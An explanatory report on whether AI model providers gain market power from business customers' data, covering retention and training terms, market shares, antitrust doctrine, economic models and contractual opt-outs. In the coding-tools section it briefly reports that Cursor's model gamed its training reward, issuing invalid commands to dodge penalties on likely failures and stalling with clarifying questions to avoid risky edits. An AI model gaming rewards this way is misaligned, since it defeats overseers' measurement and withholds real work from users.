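# Competition law and the customer data held by AI model providers

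## What customer data do AI model providers hold, and why is it a competition question?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what firms may do with market power. It covers agreements between rivals, mergers, and the conduct of single powerful firms, the last of which matters most here. Model providers are companies that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Businesses constantly send them contracts, source code, spreadsheets and instructions, because the models cannot do the work without this material.

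Customer data means everything that business customers send to a model and get back: prompts, files, outputs, tool calls (the requests a model makes to other software), corrections and ratings. The competition question is whether a few providers can use this data to gain lasting market power over other model makers or over the customers who supply it. The answer depends largely on which data a provider keeps and how it uses that data.

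### One contract, step by step

Suppose a law firm wants to check a supply contract against its standard terms. A lawyer attaches the contract and the firm's playbook (the list of clauses it accepts and refuses), then types an instruction. She may do this in the provider's own app or in a specialist legal product such as Harvey or Legora. The specialist product typically adds its own instructions and sends everything to a provider through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The provider then receives some of the legal-software company's know-how along with the law firm's documents. The firm may also rent the model through a cloud company. On Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the data processor is Amazon, not Anthropic.

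Suppose the request goes to OpenAI's API. OpenAI's developer guide, *Your data*, distinguishes two kinds of stored record. Abuse-monitoring logs may hold the prompt, the answer and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, unless it must keep them longer for legal or safety reasons. "Application state" is the data a feature must store to work. If the lawyer uploads the contract to OpenAI's file store, it stays there until the firm deletes it or it reaches a preset expiry date. A searchable index of the firm's past contracts also stays until it is deleted. Approved customers can use zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request, but this doesn't cover the file store, the indexes or OpenAI's hosted agents.

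Anthropic's periods vary even more with the product and with what the lawyer does in it. The main ones appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, a help page for business customers:

| What the law firm leaves behind | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs sent through the API | Up to 30 days |
| Chats in Claude's business apps | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
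| Chats that safety classifiers flag as violations | Up to 2 years (the classifier scores, up to 7) |
| Ratings and bug reports, with the associated data | 5 years |
| Anonymised data, if the contract allows it | Longer, with no stated limit |

The developer documentation does not quite match the first row. In it, Anthropic says it keeps no conversation content by default, except with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, which normally require 30 days' retention (a rule that many customers disliked). The same document gives a default retention period of six years for some session transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code, its apps for office work and programming. Whether a firm's contracts are kept therefore depends on which product, model and feature it uses.

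### Processing, retention, training and usage signals

Public debate about customer data tends to treat four activities as one. Processing means running the model on the contract. No privacy setting removes this step, because the provider's machines must hold the full text while they produce an answer. Retention means keeping that text afterwards.

In training, the provider uses data to adjust the model's parameters, and whatever the model has absorbed survives the deletion of the original file. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data without the customer's explicit opt-in. Customers can opt in through the API dashboard, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a "Development Partner Program", in which a customer switches on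 a setting that allows Anthropic to train on what the customer submits. Feedback can follow different rules. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, barred OpenAI from using customer content to improve the service without consent but let it exploit customer feedback without restriction.

Usage signals are what a provider can learn from how people use a model without training on the content, such as which tasks are common, where the model fails, and which features customers ask for. For example, Microsoft has published figures from six months of early access to its contract-review tool, during which more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept roughly seven in ten of the suggestions (Ambrogi, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, 2026). To know that, Microsoft had to record what lawyers accepted and rejected, but it did not have to train on their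 contracts.

The two main providers treat such information separately from customer content. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, analytics, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Anthropic's Clio system anonymises conversations and groups them into broad patterns. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff who use it for product research see no raw conversations and no single customer's behaviour, though a separate safety version can link results to accounts. It is less clear how far Clio covers business use. The article appears in *Commercial Customers*, Anthropic's help section for API and enterprise plans, which suggests that Clio does cover it. But Anthropic excluded all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers from a spring 2026 pilot that let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation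 group METR study Claude conversations.

Customers can infer little about the other activities from a promise about one of them. Opting out of training does not change whether or how long the provider keeps a customer's data. Under zero retention, the provider has no text to train on later, but it may still know that a law firm sent thousands of long documents in October and that many of the requests failed.

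### Who sells models to businesses

The market is concentrated, though which company leads it is disputed. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of business spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Menlo's next annual survey, *2026* (2026), puts Anthropic at 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. The combined share of the three rose from 88% to 95%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic through several funding rounds, as TechBriefly noted in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025), so it has a financial interest in how the market is seen.

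Other measures give different results. The payments company Ramp tracks which American businesses on its platform pay which provider, and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported its October figures. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked companies which platform they mainly use to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an earlier survey of chief information officers by another venture firm, a16z, found OpenAI well ahead on spending.

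| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Share of enterprise API spending, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian | Businesses on Ramp that pay the provider, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Marshall | Enterprises that name it as their main agent platform, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| a16z | Share of surveyed companies' model spending | not given | about 56% | not given |

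These rows measure different things, and none covers everyone. Ramp misses large companies that use other payment systems. Marshall's respondents chose to take part, and the leading platform in his survey changed almost every time he ran it. Newcomers can also still win customers, as SpaceXAI did when its share of Ramp's businesses rose from about 4% to 6.3% in a single month.

### From supplier to rival

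A provider that sells only models has little reason to take its customers' business. Providers' incentives changed in 2025 and 2026. According to Brookings, they are looking to finished applications for profit because models are becoming interchangeable and cheap, while the data centres behind them cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI model providers first competed with their own customers in coding. Cursor, a popular programming tool, ran largely on Anthropic's models, which made its maker one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a direct competitor to Cursor. Menlo Ventures estimates that yearly sales of the providers' own coding agents then grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. On those estimates, the providers' share of the market rose from just over a fifth to about 70% in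 one year.

Model providers then moved into law. Anthropic released legal and financial tools in February 2026, and shares in the legal publishers RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. It launched Claude for Legal in May. By Ambrogi's count, Google released a legal product in August, OpenAI in September and Microsoft in October. Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) describes the newest additions, including a tool that compares contracts with a company's standard terms and flags every clause that differs. The model provider now directly offers what the law firm at the start of this section requested.

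Harvey and Legora, which investors value at $15.5 billion and $5.6 billion, sell contract review too. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) points out that they built their businesses on models they do not own. Legora is also one of the outside products that Anthropic connects to Claude for Legal, so it is a partner of a company that sells a competing product.

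### The law in outline

A case against a single powerful firm begins by defining the market, meaning the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. The usual test is to imagine that one company controls all the products in a proposed market and raises their price by 5 or 10%. If so many buyers would leave that the increase would lose money, the proposed market is too narrow. The choice of market matters a great deal for AI, and the unit of measurement also affects the result. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, account for 4% of enterprise spending but 19% of usage in Menlo Ventures' figures.

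The next element is dominance, the power to act largely independently of rivals and customers, which US law calls monopoly power. The EU Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a 50% share is evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. American judges generally require a larger share. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand thought 90% was enough, 60 or 64% doubtful and 33% plainly too little. If a court accepted "enterprise API access" as a market and Menlo's 55% as the share, Anthropic could face a presumption of dominance in Europe but would probably escape a finding of monopoly power in America. Anthropic would have good arguments against the European presumption. Its share is recent, and Kharazian found that the average price of model use fell by 21% in one month, which suggests that sellers cannot ignore their customers.

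Dominance is not illegal in itself in the US or the EU. In *Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished the wilful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The EU Court of Justice similarly held in *Post Danmark* (2012) that the ban on abuse of dominance is not meant to stop a firm from winning a dominant position on its merits. The reasoning is that punishing firms for winning would discourage them from investing and cutting prices. In the EU, though, a dominant firm has a special responsibility, so conduct that is lawful for a small company can be unlawful for a dominant one.

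The law punishes abuse, which can be exclusionary or exploitative. Exclusionary abuse shuts out competitors by means other than a better offer. For example, a provider might give its own legal app privileged use of the model while degrading the service that Harvey receives. Exploitative abuse harms customers directly, through unfair prices or terms. A dominant provider might, for instance, demand training rights over every client file as a condition of access. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers both types. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act covers only exclusion, so an American monopolist may lawfully charge as much as customers will pay.

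Authorities apply these rules slowly and after the fact. The European Commission opened its case over Google's shopping results in 2010 and imposed a fine in 2017; Google lost its final appeal in 2024. That experience led the EU to adopt the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for very large platforms in advance and requires no proof of abuse in each case. Current AI investigations concentrate on other parts of the industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a reported US inquiry into the chip designer Arm and questions in the US and Europe about the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

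If an authority wins its case, it needs a remedy. A behavioural remedy requires the firm to act in a certain way, such as sharing certain data with rivals or keeping API customers' data away from the team that builds the legal app. A structural remedy changes the firm itself, usually by making it sell a business, as when the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984. Behavioural remedies need years of supervision. Structural remedies need less, but they are hard to reverse, and EU law generally treats them as a last resort.

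### Two possible harms

One worry is that customer data makes it harder for rival model makers to compete. The provider with the most customers sees the most failed tasks and corrections, uses them to improve its model, and so attracts more customers, while a newcomer starts with no such data. Economists dispute whether data gives a lasting lead. By default, the providers also do not train on business content, which removes the most obvious source of this advantage and leaves opt-in data, feedback and usage signals.

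The other worry is that a provider may learn its customers' trade and then take it over. Executives told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that they feared this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned companies that they "pay for intelligence twice", in money and in know-how, though his warning should carry somewhat less weight because he sells competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic have stated that they do not train on enterprise data, but a provider could displace its customers without doing so. To choose its next product, it may only need to know that contract review is a large and fast-growing use of its API.

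A provider may not need customer data to identify a promising market. It was clear from the business press in 2024 that programmers would pay for AI tools. Independent coding companies kept growing after the providers entered the market, though they lost share. The rise of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shows that a supplier can overtake its customers. To show that customer data helped, an investigator would need evidence of what Anthropic's product teams could see when they planned Claude Code.

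## Does customer data give a provider a lasting advantage?

Some argue that customer data gives a provider a lasting advantage through a feedback loop. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to check a supply contract and it overlooks an unusual liability clause. She points this out and pastes in her own version, so the provider now has the task, the failed answer and a better one. If the provider is allowed to use that record, it can train the next model to prefer answers like hers, or turn her case into a test for future models. The next model catches more such clauses. Other law firms notice, move to that provider, and bring their own contracts and corrections. A newcomer without customers has no such records, so its model stays worse and it attracts few customers.

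Each step in this chain can fail. The lawyer may fix the clause in her word processor, where the provider never sees the change. Her firm's contract may forbid training, as business contracts do by default. Her correction may reflect one client's taste and be useless for other contracts. The improvement may also be too small for other firms to notice, or a rival may reach the same quality in another way.

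### The warnings to business customers

Nadella's remark about paying for intelligence twice comes from the best-known version of the argument, his July 2026 essay "The Reverse Information Paradox". The title refers to a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) discusses alongside the essay. Arrow described a problem for sellers of information, which is that buyers cannot judge its worth until they see it and have no reason to pay once they have. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer takes the risk, because a company must reveal what it knows to get good work out of a model. He calls the leaked information "exhaust". It consists of prompts, the tools that agents use and, above all, corrections, and he says it leaks "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval" (an eval is a test of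 a model's work).

The comparison with Arrow is imperfect because a model provider signs a contract before it receives a customer's data and can promise not to learn from it, whereas nothing binds Arrow's buyer once he has seen the information. Nadella's paradox is therefore most serious for customers who lack the bargaining power to get that promise or cannot check that it is kept. PPC Land points out that Nadella gave no estimate of how much know-how leaks or what it is worth.

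Nadella advises companies to train models inside their own private cloud environments and to put a software layer between themselves and the models, so that they can switch. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Microsoft sells both. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and its own Copilot assistant reaches into customers' email and files, according to The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, made similar complaints that month. Palantir sells Foundry, which it promotes as a way to use any model without exposing a company's data. These commercial interests do not make the argument wrong, but they make the two executives' warnings weak evidence that the leak is large.

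*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, August 2026) makes a more detailed case. The title refers to a provider extracting information from a customer's AI use and then building products that compete with that customer. In this account, information from businesses improves the leading models and widens their lead over open-weight models. Businesses then depend more on the leading providers, which gain the expertise to enter their customers' markets. Industries such as software, law and finance are the most exposed, because their employees show the model something close to what the company sells. If many employees of one company use the same model, the provider could piece together more about the company than any one employee knows.

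Dinneen and Vagle think a provider could learn from customers' work openly, by paying for data or making access conditional on it, or covertly, by breaking or evading its contracts. At present a provider must keep customers' records until it trains the next version of its model. Under continual learning, a technique still in development, a model would update while people use it. The provider would not have to store the records, so zero data retention would no longer rule out learning from customers' work.

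They concede that it is unclear whether any provider is doing this now, so their argument is about incentives. They also list reasons why it might fail. Customers can run open-weight models on private machines, and competition among providers may prevent any of them from coercing anyone. Some of the knowledge needed to enter a market may also be tacit, so that a provider cannot reconstruct it from prompts. That last point seems especially strong for law, because a marked-up contract shows what the lawyer changed but often not why, or what the client told her on the phone.

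### What economists' models predict

Many firms can use the same data at once without using them up, which is not true of most business inputs. A law firm can show the same contract to three providers, and each can learn from it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, a 2020 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, builds on this property. It finds that society gains when many firms use the same data, but that a firm may hoard its data for fear that a rival will displace it. An advantage from data therefore depends on keeping rivals from using them, through secrecy or contract, or on being the only firm present when the data arise.

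Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled the feedback loop itself. An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers over endlessly many periods. The value of a firm's product to a customer is

s + f(min(N, M)).

In the model, a product's quality depends on how good it is without customer data and how much it has improved over the periods in which the firm has served customers. Beyond a certain point, more experience adds nothing. In the basic version, a firm that wins one period has a growing advantage and wins every later one, but the incumbent does not necessarily win the first. The firm whose product offers more total value over time wins the market, and that can be the entrant if it will eventually make better use of data.

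Suppose, using invented numbers, that the incumbent has learned all it can and its product is worth 10 in every period. The entrant's product is worth 7 in the first period, 9 in the second and 12 from the third onwards. If value counts for 90% as much with each period of delay, the incumbent's product is worth 100 in total and the entrant's about 112. The entrant can sell below cost at first, win the customers and recover its losses later. If the figure is only 50%, the totals are 20 and 17.5, and the incumbent keeps the market. A data lead therefore protects an incumbent best when rivals cannot finance a long period of losses. Hagiu and Wright assume that firms pay no fixed costs to stay in business, which makes entry look easier than it is for companies that must also pay for frontier-scale computing.

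Hagiu and Wright separate learning across users, in which one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within a single user. For example, a contract tool that has learned a firm's preferred clauses over two years has improved only for that firm. This second kind of learning creates a switching cost that grows with use. When a product learns in both ways, customers have reason to choose whatever they expect others to choose, and their expectations may keep a worse product in the lead. AI models could plausibly learn in both ways. However, in a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judged that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and lock customers in less.

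Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller reached a gloomier result in *Competing with Big Data* (2021). In their model, information about users lowers the cost of innovation. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanism. If a small firm launches a better product, the firm with more data can imitate it at lower cost and regain the lead. Investors foresee this and do not fund the small firm. The dominant firm knows it will face no challenger, so it innovates less too. Prüfer and Schottmüller also examined how a dominant firm can reuse its data to enter connected markets. Harvey and Legora have reason to fear something similar from the providers. But the prediction that the dominant firm will innovate less does not fit AI in 2026. The providers release new models every few months, and Kharazian's figures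 show prices falling fast.

A provider might also gain a lasting advantage without reading any customer data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which the customer, a company that builds a product on the provider's AI model, does the learning. Its staff find out where the AI model fails and how to instruct it, and they tune their tests and software to it. If this experience is useless with another AI model, switching becomes expensive. When such learning is strong, the provider does best to charge a low fee at first and earn its money later, once the customer has built up experience. If the experience carries over to a rival's AI model, keeping the customer is much harder. A ban on training on customer data would not reduce this form of lock-in.

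### How much is ten times the data worth?

Whether the loop gives a durable lead depends largely on how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. A simple learning curve makes this concrete. Let a model's error rate on some kind of task be

e = e0 + a·n^(-b),

where n is the number of useful customer records. The first term, e0, is the error that no amount of such data removes. The rest is reducible error, and b sets how fast it falls as n grows. The figures below are purely illustrative. They assume that a newcomer makes errors on 15% of tasks, of which 5 percentage points are irreducible, and that everything except the amount of data is equal.

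| Data compared with the newcomer | Reducible error left, b = 0.3 | Total error rate | Reducible error left, b = 0.1 | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 100% | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 10 times | 50% | 10% | 79% | 12.9% |
| 100 times | 25% | 7.5% | 63% | 11.3% |

With the steeper curve, a provider that has ten times the data makes a third fewer errors than the newcomer, and a law firm would notice the difference. With the flatter curve, the difference is about two errors per hundred tasks, which a lower price or a better interface might outweigh.

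Close rivals would differ less. If data were proportional to spending and Menlo Ventures' shares, 55% for Anthropic and 31% for OpenAI, were right, Anthropic would have about 1.8 times OpenAI's data. Its reducible error would be 84% of OpenAI's if b were 0.3, and 94% if b were 0.1. On these assumptions, customer data would protect the leading providers much more from newcomers than from each other.

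When customers opt out, a provider loses data and its error rises along the same curve. A provider that loses 90% of its data sees its reducible error double if b is 0.3 and rise by 26% if b is 0.1. If only the leader's customers opt out, the newcomer catches up. If the same share of every provider's customers opts out, the leader still has ten times the newcomer's data, so the ratio between their reducible errors stays the same. The gap in percentage points widens because both models are now worse. Widespread opt-outs may protect customers' secrets, but they would not by themselves reduce the leader's advantage.

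### Evidence from search engines

The most careful measurements come from web search, where each click shows which result a user found useful. Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same queries several times with the same algorithm and index of web pages, changing only how much past search data the algorithm could use. Human assessors then rated the quality of the results without knowing which engine had produced them. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries but hardly changed those for popular ones.

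Klein and colleagues also compared Cliqz with Google and Bing. Cliqz was about as good as Google on popular queries, but its quality fell sharply on rare ones, while Google's fell only a little. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in their data, so a small engine could match Google on popular queries and still lose the market.

Other studies that Klein and colleagues review reach similar conclusions. A 2017 study by He and colleagues analysed several hundred billion searches from two large engines and found that extra data raised the share of clicks on the top result by less and less. Popular queries accounted for most searches in their logs, contrary to the Cliqz figures, so the importance of rare queries seems to depend on the engine and on how one defines "rare". Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found in Yahoo's data that an engine learns faster when it can also follow individual users. In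 a randomised trial, Lei, Chen and Sen cut a small Chinese search engine off from the market leader's data, and clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The loss was noticeable but hardly fatal, although this engine, unlike Cliqz, could adjust its algorithm to the missing data.

If the comparison with search engines holds, customer records should help AI providers least with everyday requests, such as summarising an email, and most with unusual ones, such as a clause that appears in one shipping contract in ten thousand. But the comparison probably overstates the records' value, because a language model can often use what it has learned from related text to answer a question that nobody has asked before, whereas a search engine has little information to use when a query is new. On the other hand, a record of an agent's work may contain hours of attempts, errors and corrections, which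 is far more information than a click provides.

### The case that data are overrated

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), Abbott and Marar reject the idea of a data monopoly in generative AI. They write from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Developers can buy or license data from brokers and publishers, collect it from the web, or generate it artificially. For specialised products, they argue, having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. For example, a face-recognition system trained on 100,000 varied faces will work better in a large American city than one trained on a million faces of a single sex or race.

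Those who doubt that customer data gives a lasting advantage also point to entrants that succeeded against firms with far more users. Google overtook Yahoo, Apple and Google overtook Microsoft in smartphones, and TikTok grew alongside Instagram. In AI, OpenAI launched ChatGPT against companies with billions of users, and by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2024) had already cited the rise of OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic as proof that incumbents could not easily extend their dominance to AI.

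These examples refute the claim that a large store of user data guarantees victory, but they are weaker evidence about the data that model providers now collect. Google held vast numbers of searches and emails in 2022, but few records of people instructing a language model and correcting its answers. Its failure to stop OpenAI suggests that the wrong data do not help much, as one would expect from Abbott and Marar's point about the right data. The providers are now accumulating the right kind. The seventeen laboratories passed a fixed mark set in 2023, which did not mean that they could keep up with the leaders. According to Menlo Ventures, the three largest providers' combined share has since risen, though capital and computing power may explain the rise better than customer data.

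Abbott and Marar also raise an objection that does not depend on the size of the effect. Customers benefit when a provider uses data to improve its product, so treating every such improvement as a barrier to entry would mean treating competition itself as one. This objection is serious for the first kind of harm, to rival model makers. It is weaker for a legal-software company whose supplier has learned its methods, although that company's own customers may still gain from the new competitor.

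Meyers and Bourreau (2025) take a middle position in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*. They find that several barriers to entry have turned out lower than authorities feared, and that the sector looks competitive. But they name access to certain datasets, including a user's own history with a service, as a possible choke point that might justify targeted rules. This concession is more notable because Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.

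### Training on real use: the coding tools

Programming offers the best public evidence on what product use adds to an AI model. The developer of Cursor, a programming tool, now trains its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains it on users' reactions. The company releases a version of the model and records what users do with its output. It collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from these sessions, converts the reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

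In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The feedback loop therefore works in practice, and quickly. The quality gains are small, but they could add up over repeated cycles.

User feedback also proved hard to train on. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. Cursor's model learned to get high rewards without doing good work. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking users clarifying questions. Engineers had to find and correct both behaviors, and a rival that obtained the raw sessions would still need people who could do this.

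The data also lose value with age. Jackson and colleagues want to train a model on data it produced itself, since records from a different model make training harder and raise the risk of overdoing a change. This favours a firm with a steady stream of users over one with a large archive, which fits the argument in *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) that market power increasingly comes from control over how future data arise rather than from accumulated datasets. The preference for a model's own data also suggests that corrections to Claude's work would be worth less to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

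Cursor built Composer 2 mainly from sources other than real use, however. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained the model further on a large body of code and then on simulated programming sessions, in which software could check much of the work. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, two public tests of programming ability, and was comparable with the leading models of the time. Its successor, Composer 2.5, came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor has not disclosed what additional data it used for Composer 2.5, so outsiders cannot tell how much its customers contributed.

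Usage signals did help shape the simulations, because Cursor chose training tasks to reflect the most common ways people use the product. It drew the tasks in its private test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' real sessions. A typical task in that test changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor could get such realistic tasks without using customers' data because it employs programmers, as model providers do. Model providers employ far fewer shipping lawyers or oncologists, so customers' records may be harder to replace in those fields, although a provider can hire experts to write examples.

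Cursor's history is a rough test of the theory. Cursor already had a large base of programmers when Claude Code started with none, yet the providers' own tools overtook it. This suggests that a head start in user data is not decisive, but the comparison is far from clean because Anthropic had more money and, as Cursor's supplier, may have learned something from Cursor's traffic.

### Which data matter most, and what nobody has measured

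The most valuable records for training are probably those that show a difficult task, the model's attempt, the customer's corrections, and whether the customer kept the result. This information is hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues note that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. These records should be most valuable where tasks are rare and software cannot check the answer, as in much legal and medical work. Additional ordinary prompts about common tasks are probably worth little, because the provider already has so many.

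Who receives these records depends on who runs the application. When a lawyer works in Harvey, Harvey sees whether she accepts a clause, while the model provider may see only the request and the draft. When she works in Claude for Legal, Anthropic's systems handle the request, the draft and her decision. Providers that run their own applications therefore receive data on outcomes that they would not get from selling model access alone, even if their contracts restrict how they may use it.

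Usage signals may matter more than content to a provider entering a customer's market, because failure rates can show where a better product would sell. The data that help a provider keep an existing customer are that customer's own history and the experience of its staff, which may be worthless to anyone else.

There appears to be no published estimate of the central quantity, the value of b for business customers' corrections. Cursor's results come from one company in a field where performance is unusually easy to measure. They compare model versions and do not show how the gain changes with the amount of data. A provider could measure this by repeating the Cliqz experiment on its own model, training it with all, a tenth and none of the data that customers have agreed to share, then comparing the versions on unusual tasks from real work. Outsiders would also need to know how long any lead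 lasted after a rival released its next model. Providers already hold the opt-in data for this experiment, but they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

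## How much protection do contractual training opt-outs give?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, but they may train on individual users' chats unless those users opt out. The terms below come mainly from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Terms of Use* (2026).

| | OpenAI, business | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, consumer |
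|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | No (Nov 2026) | Yes, with an opt-out (Nov 2026) | No (Sept 2026) | Yes, with an opt-out (since Oct 2025) |
| Ratings and feedback | API customers must first switch sharing on (Sept 2026) | A rating can release the whole conversation, even after an opt-out (Nov 2026) | A rating can release the whole conversation (Aug 2026) | A rating can release the whole conversation, even after an opt-out (May 2026) |
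| Retention | API logs: up to 30 days (Nov 2026). Chats: until deleted, unless an Enterprise customer sets a limit of 90 days or more (July 2026) | Chats stay in the user's history; temporary chats last up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | API: up to 30 days. Chats: until deleted, then up to 30 days | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off (Oct 2025) |
| De-identified and usage data | Usage statistics and analytics do not count as customer content (Nov 2026) | OpenAI may use the content itself to develop its services (Jan 2026) | Anthropic may keep anonymised data longer if the contract allows | Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data (Oct 2025) |
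| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice of material changes (May 2025 version) | 30 days' notice of materially adverse changes (Jan 2026) | Notice by email | Terms changed in Oct 2025, privacy policy in July 2026 |

In 2025, Google's cloud terms barred it from training models on customers' data without permission, and Microsoft promised not to train its foundation models on prompts and documents from its business Copilot. But both companies could train models on chats from the consumer versions of Gemini and Copilot unless users opted out.

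User feedback can override the default against training on business data. When someone using Anthropic's business products rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps the entire conversation and may train on it after removing the link to the user and the customer. A lawyer who rates Claude's review of a contract may therefore make the text she pasted in available for training, though not a file that Claude read through a connection to Google Drive. OpenAI gives its API customers more control. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an organisation's owner must enable feedback sharing before staff can share feedback.

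Consumer opt-outs have more gaps. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on chats flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out. OpenAI may do the same with sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work. The ChatGPT opt-out also doesn't change a separate setting in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that controls training on a user's wider coding environment. These gaps affect companies because employees use personal accounts for work. If a lawyer pastes a client's contract into her own ChatGPT account, the consumer terms apply, whatever her firm has negotiated.

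### Anthropic's change of default in 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats. It then changed its terms and asked every user of its consumer plans to choose whether to allow training. After 8 October, users had to make that choice before they could continue using Claude. Terms.Law, which compares providers' terms, interprets the new default as allowing training unless the user turns it off. For users who allow training, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years. The change applied to new and resumed chats, and users could keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it.

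Anthropic made this change openly and gave users a real choice, so it did not break a promise. But the change shows that a provider can reverse a default within weeks when it wants more data. Business customers kept their no-training terms, perhaps because they can take large contracts elsewhere, which gives them more bargaining power than individual subscribers.

Business terms can change too. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models took effect in June 2026 and applied even to customers with zero data retention, although its purpose was safety monitoring, not training. In its business terms, OpenAI (2023) promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services, but by May 2025 the terms included an exception for customers who explicitly agree. The change may only have made the contract match existing practice, since API customers could already opt in.

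How well a contract protects against such changes depends on how the customer signed it. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could not apply its updates to an order form that both sides had already signed, unless the law required it. A small firm that accepted the terms on a web page got 30 days' notice of a material change, and could then accept it or leave. Even with a signed order form, updates relating to a newly launched feature took effect when the customer first used that feature. AI companies launch features often, so a customer could frequently come under new terms.

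### What the promise leaves open

Dinneen and Vagle think Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises are too vague. Anthropic promises not to "train models" on customer content, and OpenAI promises not to use it to "develop or improve" its services, but neither company defines its phrase. Dinneen and Vagle ask whether a provider could still use a customer's material to write tests, to adjust the standing instructions it gives the model, or to decide which model handles which request. They also ask whether "outputs" include a summary that the provider generates for itself and never shows the customer. They recommend that contracts list what the provider may do with customers' information and prohibit everything else.

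OpenAI's agreement already partly did this in May 2025. It allowed OpenAI to use customer content only as needed to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Copying a client's contract into a permanent test set would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. It is less clear whether Anthropic's narrower wording covers such copying, because testing a model is not training it, though a duty of confidentiality might still forbid the copying.

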